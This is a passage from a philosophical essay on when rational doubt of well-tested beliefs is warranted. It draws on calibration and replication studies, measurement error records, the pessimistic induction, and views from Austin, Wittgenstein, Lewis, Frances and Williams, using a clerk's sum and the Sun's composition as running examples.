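Lasonen-Aarnio's more recent work partly accepts this criticism. According to Agolli, she holds that a person who keeps a belief despite a credible warning is open to criticism even if the belief is justified. That person's disposition is bad because people who ignore credible warnings usually end up wrong. It would be better to heed only the accurate warnings, but she thinks that dispositions like this "are not normally humanly feasible", since a person would need to be sensitive to errors she had failed to notice. Her 2026 book develops this into a general account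 of the best dispositions available to beings like us. Her view now distinguishes whether the detective's evidence supports her belief from whether the detective is disposed to handle warnings well. This distinction seems sensible, and it makes most of the disagreement about the detective look smaller.

Philosophers still disagree about whether such conflicts can be rational. Agolli reports that in 2026 Alex Worsnip argued that in a central class of cases people should put coherence between their beliefs ahead of following the evidence, while Claire Field argued that some incoherent combinations are valuable, partly because they prompt people to inquire further.

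Agolli questions whether giving way is always the best available policy. He imagines an AI agent that reaches 1,000 conclusions and receives a warning about each. The warnings are accurate in 900 cases, and in the other 100 the agent's reasoning was sound. Keeping a sound conclusion earns a point and keeping an unsound one loses a point, so the agent scores 0 if it gives up every conclusion and −800 if it keeps them all. But if it has an internal signal that is present in 95 of the 100 sound cases and only 45 of the 900 unsound ones, it can score 50 by keeping a conclusion only when the signal is present. Agolli says that nobody has yet shown that any AI system has such a signal. To resist Alex's warning, the detective would likewise need some sign that is far more common on her good nights than on her bad ones, and her confidence can't be that sign because she is always confident.

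### Distrusting oneself as a habit

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks people should study their own reliability, but he opposes making a habit of self-distrust. In his view, we should spend most of our time thinking about the question itself, less on how reliable we and other people are, and very little on how good we are at judging reliability. Someone trying to understand Japan's interest rates should not spend most of her time wondering whether she is competent to do so. When she considers her own reliability, she should judge herself as she would judge anyone else. If she made excuses for a bad argument last Tuesday, she should expect to do the same this Tuesday.

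He criticises a form of modesty that lets us judge our own reliability only as members of some very broad group. Many people wrongly think that they reason better than average. Someone who has studied probability and practised making estimates might think that she is an exception. The modest reply is that the others also think they are exceptions, so she should ignore her training and assume that she is as fallible as the group as a whole.

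Yudkowsky argues that the same rule would make us doubt that we are awake. People sleep about a third of the time, and dreamers usually believe they are awake. If we could consider only the fact that we think we are awake, we should be about 67 per cent confident that we are. He finds this absurd, because waking experience is very different from dreaming and we may take that difference into account, even though dreamers fail to notice it.

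Some experiences are much more common in waking life than in dreams, so having them is strong evidence that we are awake. But the detective's feeling of having solved the case is equally common on her good nights and her bad ones, so it is no evidence that she is having a good night.

Yudkowsky defers to other people when he has specific evidence that he should. He and his colleague Anna Salamon once disagreed about how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort they have already spent and can't recover. She wanted to find some volunteers and improvise a lesson, but he insisted on writing a careful script, which took about two months and then failed. She had understood his reasons and still disagreed, so he concluded that he was no better than her at judging which of them was thinking more clearly. Since then he has been reluctant to disagree with her once she has heard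 his reasons, but he didn't start deferring to everybody.

Critics of his view point to forecasting tournaments, where a careful average of many people's forecasts beats almost every individual forecaster. That is a good reason for a forecaster to give weight to other people's estimates, but not to weight them all equally. Some forecasters do better than others year after year, and their records are specific evidence that they deserve more trust.

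The choice of group also matters when somebody tells the astronomer that scientists have often been wrong. If she has to group her belief with every scientific claim ever made, she may have to doubt it a good deal. But if she can group it with claims that have survived a century of checks by several methods, she needs to know how often such claims have failed.

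## How often do well-tested beliefs turn out to be wrong?

The astronomer can't look up how often well-tested beliefs turn out to be wrong, because nobody seems to have taken a few thousand claims that had each survived decades of independent checks and counted how many later failed. Researchers have counted errors in groups of claims that resemble hers to varying degrees, and the error rates range from about one in two to about one in a thousand. Philosophers of science have also collected examples of theories that once looked well supported but were later rejected, and some argue that the same will happen to today's science.

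### Answers people felt sure of

In *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more common, and what odds they would give that they were right. When people gave odds of 100 to 1, they should have been wrong about 1 per cent of the time, but they were wrong 27 per cent of the time. When they gave odds of a million to one, they were still wrong about 10 per cent of the time.

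*The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) summarises other experiments in which people named a range that should have had a 98 per cent chance of containing some quantity. Between 20 and 45 per cent of the true values fell outside these ranges.

*The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes a defence of such narrow ranges. In everyday life people give up some accuracy to be more informative, and a guest who says "5:30ish" helps his host more than one who says "between 5 and 8". A commenter answers that people could still widen the range when a researcher asks for a 90 per cent range. The defence also doesn't apply to the questions about causes of death, where people could have given lower odds without making their answers vaguer.

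Some people do judge their own accuracy well. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* reports some evidence that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence. All of them get regular feedback. A forecaster who says "70 per cent chance of rain" several hundred times a year soon learns how often it rains on those days. An astronomer gets no such practice with the composition of stars, so her feeling of certainty is poor evidence that she is right, and she has to look at the record of measurements instead.

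### Measurements and their margins

Physicists usually publish a measurement with a margin called the standard uncertainty. If errors follow the bell curve, the true value lies within one margin of the published figure about 68 per cent of the time and within two margins about 95 per cent. Later, more precise measurements show whether the margin was realistic.

*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) made this comparison for quantities such as the speed of light. Its surprise index is the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 margins from the old one. The index should be 2 per cent if the margins are accurate, but according to Hammitt and Shlyakhter it was between about 10 and 40 per cent.

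Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, carried out a much larger study, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He included a quantity only if researchers had measured it independently at least five times and stated their uncertainties. He then paired the measurements of each quantity and divided the difference between them by their combined margin:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two results and u₁ and u₂ their margins. If one laboratory reports 100 ± 3 and another 120 ± 4, z is 20/5, or 4.

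| Field | Pairs with z above 2 | Above 5 | Above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% | 4.2% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Bell curve | 4.6% | 0.00006% | practically never |

Some of the errors behind these figures were blunders, such as one laboratory's report that a water sample's radioactivity was 139,352 units when the true value was about 31. Others took careful researchers years to find. A German team's measurement of the strength of gravity differed from the accepted value by fifty margins of error, and the team took eight years to trace the discrepancy to a plausible but false assumption about one instrument. At the American standards institute, a ring that held samples in position slipped slowly for 35 years and spoiled measurements of radioactive half-lives.

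Bailey suggests that large errors are so common because researchers manage very few checks that are really independent. In his data, the share of disagreements larger than z falls roughly as 1/z^ν, where ν (nu) is about 2 in nuclear physics and a little over 3 in medicine. In his model, ν is slightly more than the number of independent checks minus one, so a ν of 2 means fewer than three such checks behind a typical result, even if the researchers believe they made more. When ν is 2, disagreements twice as large are only four times rarer. For measurements of physical standards by six leading national laboratories, ν is about 10, and disagreements twice as large are about a thousand times rarer. Even there, Bailey expects about one result in a thousand to be off by more than five margins, which he treats as roughly the best that anyone achieves.

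Agreement between measurements can mislead too. Henrion and Fischhoff describe a quantity in particle physics for which six measurements made before 1973 agreed reasonably well. Later, more accurate measurements all differed from the earlier average by about seven margins, and nobody could explain the difference by how the experiments were done. Bailey found that physicists' results tend to agree better when they were published around the same time, which suggests that shared methods or expectations make them more alike. He warns that repeated measurements "may all agree but all be (somewhat) wrong".

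A measurement can miss by several times its stated margin of error and still be nearly right. Robert Millikan's 1912 figure for the charge of the electron was off by three times his margin, but the margin was so small that the error was only 0.6 per cent. In *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, Shlyakhter (1994) followed measurements of how long a free neutron lasts before it decays. The errors shrank over the years, but not relative to the margins, because physicists kept narrowing the margins as well. The latest published range will therefore be wrong quite often, but the looser belief that a free neutron lasts about a quarter of an hour will be right.

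"The Sun is mostly hydrogen and helium" is a loose claim of this second sort. The two recent estimates of the heavier elements' share differ by 0.2 percentage points. If we take that as the margin, the share would have to be wrong by about 240 margins before hydrogen and helium made up less than half of the Sun. In nuclear physics, 0.9 per cent of pairs of measurements disagree by more than ten margins. If Bailey's pattern for that field holds as far out as 240 margins, which nobody has checked, disagreements that large should be 24², or 576, times rarer, occurring in about one pair in 64,000. This figure is for a single pair of measurements in a field where large errors are frequent.

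Forecasts do much worse than measurements. Shlyakhter compared American energy forecasts made between 1983 and 1987 with what happened in 1990. About a quarter of the forecasts missed by more than a hundred times their margin. He left these out of his analysis because uncertainty about the model's inputs couldn't explain them. He recommends widening a new estimate's margin by a safety factor based on the record of similar estimates.

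### Findings that other teams repeated

Most published findings are claims that some effect exists, often based on one study, rather than measurements of a known quantity. The largest recent test of such claims comes from a programme called SCORE, which involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

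For *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner, Abatayo, Daley and colleagues randomly selected papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018, and found teams willing to repeat 274 positive claims from 164 of them. Reviewers approved each plan in advance, and the studies were typically large enough to have a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the original size. A replication counted as successful if it found a statistically significant result in the original direction. This happened for 55 per cent of the claims, or 49 per cent when each paper counted equally. In about one paper in ten, the replication found a significant result in the opposite direction.

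The effects also shrank, from a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A factor that had seemed to account for about 6 per cent of the variation between people therefore accounted for about 1 per cent. The researchers expected some shrinkage, since they repeated only positive results and a study that overestimates an effect is more likely to report one. Their success rate ranged from 29 to 75 per cent across thirteen definitions of a successful replication.

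Laboratory biology may be no better. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative repeated biomedical experiments by Brazilian researchers and reported in 2025 that between 15 and 45 per cent replicated, depending on the criterion for success.

These figures don't measure the share of findings that are false. Tyner and colleagues say that a single failed replication doesn't justify concluding that the original claim was wrong, because the new study may have differed in some way that matters or missed a real effect by chance. They are just as cautious about a single success, since both studies may share a design flaw, such as a faulty questionnaire.

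Further successful replications quickly raise the odds that a finding is real, provided they are independent. Suppose a finding has even odds of being real, and a replication would succeed 95 per cent of the time if it is. If there is no effect, the replication would still give a significant result in the original direction about 2.5 per cent of the time. One success raises the odds to 38 to 1, and a second raises them to 1,444 to 1.

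Tests of ego depletion are a notorious example in psychology of successes that were not independent. According to this theory, willpower draws on a limited supply, so people who have just resisted one temptation do worse at the next task. In 2010 Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled 198 tests and found a fairly strong effect. In 2016 Hagger and others published a replication by 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants, and the effect was close to zero. The difference is probably partly because researchers had tended to publish the tests that worked. A test can't expose a false belief if nobody would have heard about its failure, so although the finding had been repeated many times, it had never been well tested.

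### The argument from the history of science

Low replication rates say little about theories that thousands of scientists have used for decades. A different argument is aimed at exactly those theories:

1. Scientists in the past held many theories that were successful and that we now think false.
2. Today's successful theories are not better placed than those were.
3. So today's successful theories are probably false too.

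Philosophers call this the pessimistic induction, and usually trace it to Larry Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). Laudan listed a dozen theories, including the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, phlogiston (a substance that burning things supposedly gave off), caloric (a fluid that supposedly made things hot) and the ether (the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled). He said he could extend the list almost indefinitely, with perhaps half a dozen such discarded theories for every successful past theory we still accept. His aim was narrower than that of the argument above. He was answering philosophers who held that the success of science would be a miracle unless its theories were at least roughly true, so he needed only examples of successful theories that were not even roughly true.

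The first premise depends on what counts as success. Physicians could use the humours to explain almost any illness after the event, but could predict very little with them. If a successful theory must have predicted something surprising that observers then confirmed, most of the theories on Laudan's list no longer count, but the ether theory still does. In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a competition with a theory of light as waves in the ether. One of the judges, Siméon Poisson, worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a round disc, which he thought absurd. Another judge, François Arago, did the experiment and found the spot. Yet physicists now think that there is no ether.

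The philosopher Moti Mizrahi objects that a list of striking failures is not a representative sample. You can't learn how often bridges collapse by collecting photographs of collapsed ones. When Mizrahi drew theories at random from reference works, he found that scientists still accepted most of them and had abandoned only a small minority. His sample is better than a hand-picked list, but it is also biased, because editors of modern reference works have more reason to include theories that scientists still use.

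Peter Lewis (not the David Lewis who wrote about knowledge) argues that even a true first premise doesn't support the conclusion, because the premise leaves out how common true theories were among those proposed. In an invented example, scientists in an early period propose 1,000 theories, of which 10 are true. All the true ones succeed, and so do 5 per cent of the false ones, about 50. There are then about five false successful theories for every true one, close to Laudan's half a dozen to one. But success is still a good sign of truth, since 95 per cent of false theories fail. If half of 1,000 theories proposed in a later period are true, the same success rates give 500 true successful theories and 25 false ones, so fewer than 5 per cent of the successful theories are false.

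A defender of science will say that more of today's proposals are true because today's scientists start from better background knowledge, but the pessimist doubts whether that knowledge is true. P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender concluded in 2004 that nobody knows these base rates, so neither side can win an argument about scientific theories in general. They recommend arguing about particular theories on the evidence for each. That seems right, and it is a large concession for the pessimist, who wanted to cast doubt on a theory without looking at its evidence.

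Ludwig Fahrbach attacks the second premise by pointing out how recent most scientific work is. The amount of scientific work has long doubled roughly every 15 to 20 years. If it doubles every 20, half of all scientific work was done in the last 20 years, and only about 3 per cent is more than a century old. Almost all of Laudan's examples come from that 3 per cent. Fahrbach says that over the past century scientists have kept theories such as evolution, the periodic table and the germ theory of disease, while testing them far more severely than anyone tested phlogiston.

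K. Brad Wray replies that growth of this kind looks the same from any date. A physicist in 1890 could also have said that most scientific work was recent and that the best theories had survived it, and she would have had in mind Newtonian mechanics and the ether theory, both since replaced. Fahrbach still has the stronger argument if he relies on how long and how severely scientists have tested a theory rather than on the growth itself. But then his argument supports only theories with such a record, not this year's theories.

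### Theories nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford's *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) argues from the track record of theorists rather than of theories. Scientists often accept a theory because it does better than every rival they can think of. That method is reliable only if they have thought of the true theory, and Stanford argues that they have repeatedly failed to. Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann each proposed a theory of heredity without thinking of alternatives that fitted the evidence of the time equally well and that later biologists adopted. Stanford says we have no reason to think scientists now are better at imagining alternatives.

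Base rates matter less to this argument, because it concerns a human weakness that we can observe. It also gives a specific reason for doubt, unlike the general point that people make mistakes. The argument is stronger the more a belief rests on eliminating rivals. It is strong against a theory of the first instants of the universe, because physicists have little else to go on. It is weaker against the belief that certain bacteria cause a disease, when doctors can see the bacteria under a microscope, grow them and use them to produce the disease.

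The astronomers' case lies somewhere between the two. Russell's mistake about hydrogen was one of judgement, since he had considered the idea and rejected it. But astronomers had also once met an alternative that nobody had imagined. In 1868 they saw a line in sunlight that matched no known element, and they named the element behind it helium nearly three decades before chemists isolated it on Earth. Chemists have since found that each element has a whole number of protons, and they have filled every place in the series up to the heaviest they can make, so there is no place left for another light element. Stanford could answer that the unconceived alternative might lie in the physics that connects the spectrum to the quantities of each element. That can't be ruled out, but the alternative would also have to account for the oscillations.

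### What survives when a theory goes

A theory contains many claims, and scientists seldom reject them all at once. Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos argue that the parts that produced successful predictions tend to survive, and that the parts scientists later dropped had not contributed to those predictions. Physicists still use Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects, although they no longer believe in the ether, the medium he thought light travelled through.

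It is hard to identify the working parts in advance. Stanford objects that the defenders pick them out by seeing what survived, which guarantees that they are right. Nineteenth-century physicists would not have picked out the equations as the working parts and left out the ether. James Clerk Maxwell thought there could be no doubt that some material substance filled the space between the planets. So the reply explains well enough how a false theory could succeed, but it only helps today's scientists a little in deciding which of their own beliefs to rely on.

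Newton's physics offers better help. In Nautilus' *David Deutsch Explains Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (2015), the physicist David Deutsch says that Newton turned out to be wrong, but that physicists didn't go back to Kepler or to an Earth at the centre of the universe. They went forward to general relativity. Any successor also had to give nearly the same answers as Newton wherever Newton's had passed their tests. For momentum, the size of the disagreement between Newton and relativity depends on speed:

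| Moving object | Speed | How much larger the momentum is than Newton's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner | 250 metres per second | 3 parts in 10 trillion |
| Earth in its orbit | 30 kilometres per second | 5 parts in a billion |
| Particle | a tenth of the speed of light | 0.5% |
| Particle | nine tenths of the speed of light | 129% |

Nobody before the late nineteenth century had tested the theory at speeds like those in the last two rows. For gravity, the clearest sign of a problem was Mercury's orbit, which turned by 43 seconds of arc per century (about a hundredth of a degree) more than astronomers could explain. Newton's claim that gravity is a force acting instantly at a distance was false, and successful tests on cannonballs and planets had given it no support beyond confirming the theory's numerical predictions. But at moderate speeds and in weak gravity, bodies do move very nearly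 as his equations describe.

Isaac Asimov pointed out in *The Relativity of Wrong* (1988) that people who thought the Earth was flat and people who thought it was a perfect sphere were both wrong, but the second mistake was far smaller. A flat surface doesn't drop away at all, a sphere of the Earth's size drops by about 8 inches in the first mile, and the real Earth, which bulges at the equator, drops by between 7.973 and 8.027 inches. Deutsch says that our knowledge at any time "hasn't even scratched the surface". That may well be true of how much remains to be found out, but it doesn't follow that what we have found out is likely to be far from the truth.

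The claim about the Sun has already survived changes of this kind. When Payne made it in 1925, nobody had discovered the neutron, and physicists didn't propose that protons consist of smaller particles until nearly forty years later. They changed their minds about what hydrogen is, but this gave no one a reason to think the Sun contained less of it.

### A test for science that will last

Peter Vickers thinks we can tell in advance which claims will survive. In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022) he proposes, roughly, that a claim is safe when at least 95 per cent of the relevant scientists would state it as a fact, without hedging, and those scientists form a large, international and diverse community. He argues that no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned. One advantage of the standard is that outsiders can apply it. For example, they can find out what astronomers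 around the world say without understanding spectral lines.

Critics can point to mistakes on which most experts agreed. For decades many geologists dismissed the idea that continents move, and biologists counted 48 human chromosomes. Vickers can reply that opinion about the continents varied between countries, and that few people were counting chromosomes. These replies are fair, because he set his conditions without reference to which claims turned out true. But each reply leaves him fewer claims to use as evidence. Communities as large and varied as he requires have also mostly existed only since the middle of the twentieth century, so there may not have been enough time for a claim that meets his conditions to be overturned.

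A more serious worry is that agreement is only a stand-in for evidence. Ninety-five percent of scientists may agree because many groups have tried to prove one another wrong and failed, or because they all learned the same thing from the same textbook. The second explanation is less likely when the group is large and diverse, though Bailey's results suggest that shared expectations have some influence even on people who measure carefully. Vickers also has to say which scientists are relevant, since a survey of only homeopaths would find a firm consensus that homeopathy works.

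### Which class does a belief belong to?

The choice of experts is one case of what the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called the problem of the reference class. We estimate how likely a claim is to be wrong by looking at how often similar claims have been wrong, but every claim is similar to many others in different ways. For example, the astronomers' view of the Sun is a confidently held belief, a published scientific finding, a result of measurement and a claim on which nearly all experts agree.

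| Class | How often its members failed |
|---|---|
| Answers people gave at odds of a million to one | About 10% were wrong |
| Published positive claims in social and behavioural science | 45% did not replicate |
| Pairs of measurements of the same quantity | 2 to 12% disagreed by more than five margins |
| Physical standards measured by leading national laboratories | About 0.1% were off by more than five margins |
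| Claims that meet Vickers's criteria | No failures, by his account |

These rates don't measure quite the same thing. A failed replication doesn't prove the original result false, and a result that misses by five margins of error may still be right to within 1 per cent. Even so, people can cite whichever rate suits them, such as the second row to sound doubtful about the Sun or the last row to sound confident.

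Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. We must also be able to check whether a claim belongs to the class without knowing whether the claim is true. We can do this for claims that several independent methods support. The class of claims that scientists were right about has a perfect record, but it is useless because we would have to know that a claim is true to place it there.

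A broad class gives only a starting point. If the astronomer begins with published findings in general, and borrows the 55 per cent from social science for want of a better figure, her odds are about 1.2 to 1. She then has to consider what she knows about this particular finding. Suppose three independent methods have each confirmed it, and that each would have done so 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 5 per cent of the time if it were false. Each confirmation multiplies the odds by 19, which brings them to about 8,400 to 1, a credence of roughly 0.9999. Someone who quotes only the 55 per cent ignores these confirmations. If the methods share a flaw, however, the odds will rise much less.

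The narrowest classes have the opposite problem of containing few cases. If none of *n* independent claims has failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, since at that rate there would be a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. With 30 claims that limit is about 10 per cent, and with 300 it is 1 per cent. A record of similar claims therefore can't by itself justify a credence of 0.9999 in the accepted account of the Sun's composition, because showing that such claims fail less than once in ten thousand times would require following some thirty thousand of them for long enough to see which ones failed.

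## Where can a rational line be drawn between accepted and doubted claims?

Nobody will follow thirty thousand claims for decades before trusting one of them, and philosophers have proposed several rules for when people may stop checking. Under a good rule, we would doubt the clerk's unchecked total and accept the claim about the Sun's composition, for a better reason than that everyone wants those answers. The rule would also allow a secure belief to become doubtful, since some have turned out to be false.

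### Doubts with a specific ground

Peirce thought that Descartes had only pretended to doubt everything. In 1868 he urged philosophers not to "pretend to doubt in philosophy what we do not doubt in our hearts". He predicted that anyone who followed Descartes's method would end up formally recovering the beliefs they had formally given up. For Peirce, real doubt is an uneasy state that drives a person to inquire until the unease goes. It needs a cause, often a surprise, and merely turning a statement into a question doesn't produce it.

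The supervisor's worry about the long column is a real doubt in this sense, and the astronomer has no such worry about hydrogen. But a lazier supervisor might not worry about the column even though he should. So the useful part of Peirce's view here is his demand for a positive reason to doubt, whatever the person feels.

The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin described what such a reason might look like. In *Other Minds* (1946) he imagines someone who claims to know that the bird in the garden is a goldfinch because it has a red head. A listener who objects that this isn't enough must have in mind some "more or less definite lack", for example that goldfinches also have characteristic markings around the eye, or that woodpeckers have red heads too. If he can't name anything when pressed, Austin thinks it silly of him to go on objecting. The evidence is enough if it leaves no room, for present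 purposes, for a competing description of the bird, and it need not also show that the goldfinch isn't stuffed.

Someone can ask whether a goldfinch is stuffed if he has some reason to suspect it. Austin observes that people ask whether a thing is real only when they have in mind a particular way it might not be. An oasis might be a mirage and a goldfinch might be stuffed, but nobody suspects a goldfinch of being a mirage. There are recognised ways of settling each suspicion. A philosopher who asks whether a table is real, without saying what might be wrong with it, gives us nothing to test. Austin compares this to a conjuror asking a member of the audience to confirm that a hat is perfectly ordinary. The volunteer uneasily agrees, with no idea what to guard against.

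Austin applies this to human fallibility. He says our senses and intellect are inherently fallible but not "inveterately so", just as any machine can break down but good ones seldom do. He agrees that people who are aware that they may be mistaken shouldn't say that they know. But he thinks this awareness requires a concrete reason to suspect a mistake in the case at hand, not just the knowledge that one is human. Likewise, Austin says, someone who says "I promise, but I may fail" must mean that something in particular might stop him, because his listeners already knew that he was a weak human being.

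The clerk's total fails Austin's test because the column was long, the hour was late and nobody has checked it. Each of these reasons for doubt also suggests a remedy. The person who tells the astronomer that scientists make mistakes hasn't identified anything missing from her evidence. If he said that her model of the solar atmosphere handled helium badly, she would have something to look into, and if he were right, her secure belief would become a little less secure.

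Read strictly, though, the demand for a definite lack protects too many claims from doubt. A supervisor who knows that one in ten of a clerk's totals is wrong has good reason to doubt the next one, even if he can't point to a wrong digit. A psychologist who knows how many findings in her field failed to replicate should be wary of a new one before she has found any flaw in it. Stanford's worry is about rival theories that nobody can name because nobody has thought of them yet. A record of errors in similar cases therefore has to count as a ground for doubt. Scientists' past errors are also a record, but they come from such a mixed group of claims that they give us very little reason to doubt what we believe about the Sun. Whether we have a ground for doubt is then a matter of degree, which depends on how closely the record fits the case.

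### What people hold fast while they test

In the eighteen months before his death in 1951, Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote the notes later published as *On Certainty*. One of his questions could apply to the clerk. A person may check a multiplication by doing it twice or having someone else go over it. But should he have twenty people go over it, and would that make it more certain? Wittgenstein thought that justification has to end somewhere, and that we can then say only that this is how we calculate.

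Wittgenstein also noticed that every test takes something for granted. The colleague who adds up the clerk's column doesn't wonder whether the figures change while she looks away. If she did, she couldn't check anything. He compares such fixed points to hinges, which must stay put for the door to turn. In his older entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Klein quotes Wittgenstein's remark "A doubt without an end is not even a doubt" and takes it to mean that doubting presupposes some way to remove the doubt.

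Astronomers have tested what the Sun is made of, so its composition isn't a hinge of the deepest kind. But they now take it for granted when they test other things, such as models of the solar interior. The clerk's total has no such role, since nobody would use it to check whether the office calculator works.

It is less clear why people are entitled to their hinges. In an awkward example, Wittgenstein wrote that it was certain that nobody had ever been to the Moon, since "our whole system of physics forbids us to believe it". He was right that nobody had been there but wrong about physics, and American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, the year *On Certainty* appeared. His account does allow for such changes. He compares settled beliefs to a river bed, which shifts, though more slowly than the water. That describes well how a secure belief can become open to doubt. But if we learn that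 a community treats a belief as settled, we learn how its members reason, and the belief may still be false. The astronomers' best reason for treating their view of the Sun as settled is the tests it passed before they stopped testing it.

### Possibilities we may ignore

In 1970 the philosopher Fred Dretske argued that a zoo visitor can know that the animals he sees are zebras without being able to rule out that they are mules painted to look like zebras, because that possibility isn't a relevant alternative. Dretske accepted the awkward consequence that the visitor knows the animals are zebras, and knows that zebras aren't mules, yet doesn't know that these animals aren't painted mules. He therefore had to reject the closure principle that the vat argument relies on.

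A person's surroundings can make an alternative relevant without anyone noticing. In 1976, Alvin Goldman described a driver who sees a barn in good light and believes it is a barn. He is right, but the district is full of papier-mâché fronts that look just like barns from the road. Most people feel that the driver doesn't know he is looking at a barn, although he would have known it with the same view on an ordinary road.

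So everything depends on which alternatives are relevant. Lewis, whose definition of knowledge sets aside the possibilities that we are properly ignoring, gives an unusually full list of rules for ignoring them. We may never ignore:

- what is actually the case;
- a possibility to which the person gives, or ought to give, a high enough degree of belief;
- a possibility that strikingly resembles one that we may not ignore;
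- a possibility that we are paying attention to.

Unless one of these rules prevents it, we may assume that perception, memory and testimony are working properly, that a sample is representative, that the best explanation is true, and that the people around us are right in what they normally assume.

How strongly we must believe in a possibility before we can no longer ignore it depends partly on what is at stake. Jurors have to consider fairly improbable alternatives, because convicting an innocent person would be terrible. But Lewis says they may still ignore the possibility that a marvellously trained dog fired the fatal shot, unless the world's greatest dog-trainer was the victim's mortal enemy.

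The rule about resemblance explains why I don't know that my lottery ticket will lose, even if the odds are ten million to one. One ticket is actually going to win, and nobody may ignore that. The possibility that my ticket wins is just like it, so I may not ignore that either. If Lewis is right about lotteries, the line between known and unknown claims can't simply be a line between probabilities, because the chance that a ticket in such a lottery will win is far smaller than the doubt of one in ten thousand we have allowed for the Sun.

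Lewis's rules correctly count the clerk's sum as doubtful and the astronomer's belief about the Sun's composition as acceptable. The supervisor ought to give a slip in the addition a credence of about 0.1, so he can't ignore it. Nobody has reason to give noticeable credence to an iron Sun, and the astronomer may assume that her instruments work and that her colleagues report what they find. Her belief would become doubtful if evidence built up for a rival composition.

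The rule about attention, however, means that the astronomer loses her knowledge in a philosophy seminar. Piazza and Dolcini (2020), in *Possibilities Regained*, call this the bad news about Lewis's account. Lewis expected the complaint, and saw that a fallibilist could reword his definition to set aside possibilities we *could* properly have ignored, and could then attend to a demon without losing any knowledge. He calls the result a standoff, because he designed his own version to explain why the sceptic's argument seems so hard to resist. But even if he is right about the word "know", attending to a possibility doesn't make it more probable. After discussing demons, an astronomer may hesitate to say that she knows what the Sun is made of, but she has no new reason to doubt it.

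Two of the other rules cause more trouble. A deceiving demon would give us exactly the evidence we have, so every demon world resembles the actual one in that respect. Lewis has to say that this resemblance doesn't count, and he admits that the exception looks ad hoc and that he doesn't know how to avoid it. People also can't always tell whether they are obeying the rule about what is actually the case. If the clerk made a slip, the supervisor may not ignore slips, but the supervisor is trying to find out whether the clerk made one. Lewis says he is judging people's success in knowing, not their effort. The rule about degrees of belief is the useful one for someone deciding what to check.

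### Possibilities that experts take seriously

Bryan Frances (2005), in *Skepticism Comes Alive*, argues that if we must rule out relevant alternatives, we know much less than we think. He imagines that scientists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. Most blame a meteorite, but many highly respected ones favour a solar flare or a series of supervolcanoes. Jo learned the meteorite theory as a child. At university she finds out about the other theories and can't refute them, but she keeps her belief, which happens to be true. Frances thinks she no longer knows it, although someone who had never heard of the dispute might. Similarly, a walker who thinks a tree is a fir can't claim to know it after a tree expert tells her that spruces and hemlocks look the same from where they are standing.

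Few people would object to this. But some experts in philosophy and cognitive science hold that no ordinary object has a colour, that nobody believes anything, that nobody has character traits, or that all pains are in the brain. Frances assumes that these theories are false, but most people who have heard of them can't refute them, which puts those people in Jo's position. He concludes that they don't know that fire engines are red or that they sometimes have pains in their lower backs, while their friends who have read no philosophy do know these things. He adds that the people who lose this knowledge are better informed than those who keep it, and that they can get it back if somebody rules out the theories for them.

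The test gives sensible answers about the Sun. No respected group of astronomers now thinks that it is mostly iron, so an astronomer can still know what it is made of. In 1925, a student who had read Payne's thesis and heard what Russell thought of it was much like Jo. By the 1930s, students in the same department were no longer in that position. But Frances's argument also implies that an astronomer who has read some philosophy of colour knows what the Sun is made of yet doesn't know that her coat is red. He admits that such results are hard to accept.

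Critics have raised a dilemma about what makes a hypothesis "live". If endorsement by respected experts is enough, then the denial of Frances's principle is live, because many respected epistemologists reject the principle. By the principle's own standard, people who know this can't know that it is true. If instead a live hypothesis must *deserve* to be taken seriously, we have to look at the reasons for it, and it isn't obvious that "nobody believes anything" deserves more attention than the hypothesis that we are brains in vats.

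How strongly an expert's endorsement supports a claim depends on how reliably experts have been right about that kind of question. Palaeontologists can check their opinions against rocks and fossils. Philosophers who study colour have argued for centuries without anything comparable to settle the matter, so when some of them deny that coats have colours, that should give us less reason for doubt than a disagreement among palaeontologists would.

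### Who has to give reasons

A sceptic can keep asking "How do you know?" after every answer. Michael Williams thinks this works only because we let the sceptic assume that believers must always justify their beliefs, even to someone who gives no reason for asking. In *Problems of Knowledge* (2001) he replaces this assumption with a "default and challenge structure", in which a person is entitled to a belief unless there is some reason against it, much as a court presumes that a defendant is innocent. Anyone who challenges the belief needs grounds, which others may question in turn. Austin similarly thinks we are entitled to trust testimony unless we have a concrete reason not to.

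On this view, the supervisor may start by taking the clerk's total on trust. Once he hears about the sleepless night, he has a specific reason to doubt the total, and it needs new support before he can accept it again. Payne's claim, by contrast, went from doubted to accepted. Russell challenged it on definite grounds, she and others answered him, and the burden of proof now falls on anyone who wants to reopen the question.

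But "people make mistakes" is also well supported, so a sceptic could offer it as a supported challenge. Williams's rule excludes it only if a challenge must give support for thinking that *this* belief is probably wrong, or at least less probable than its holder supposes. That version of the rule is close to Vavova's requirement of a good independent reason, and Schoenfield's objection applies to it too.

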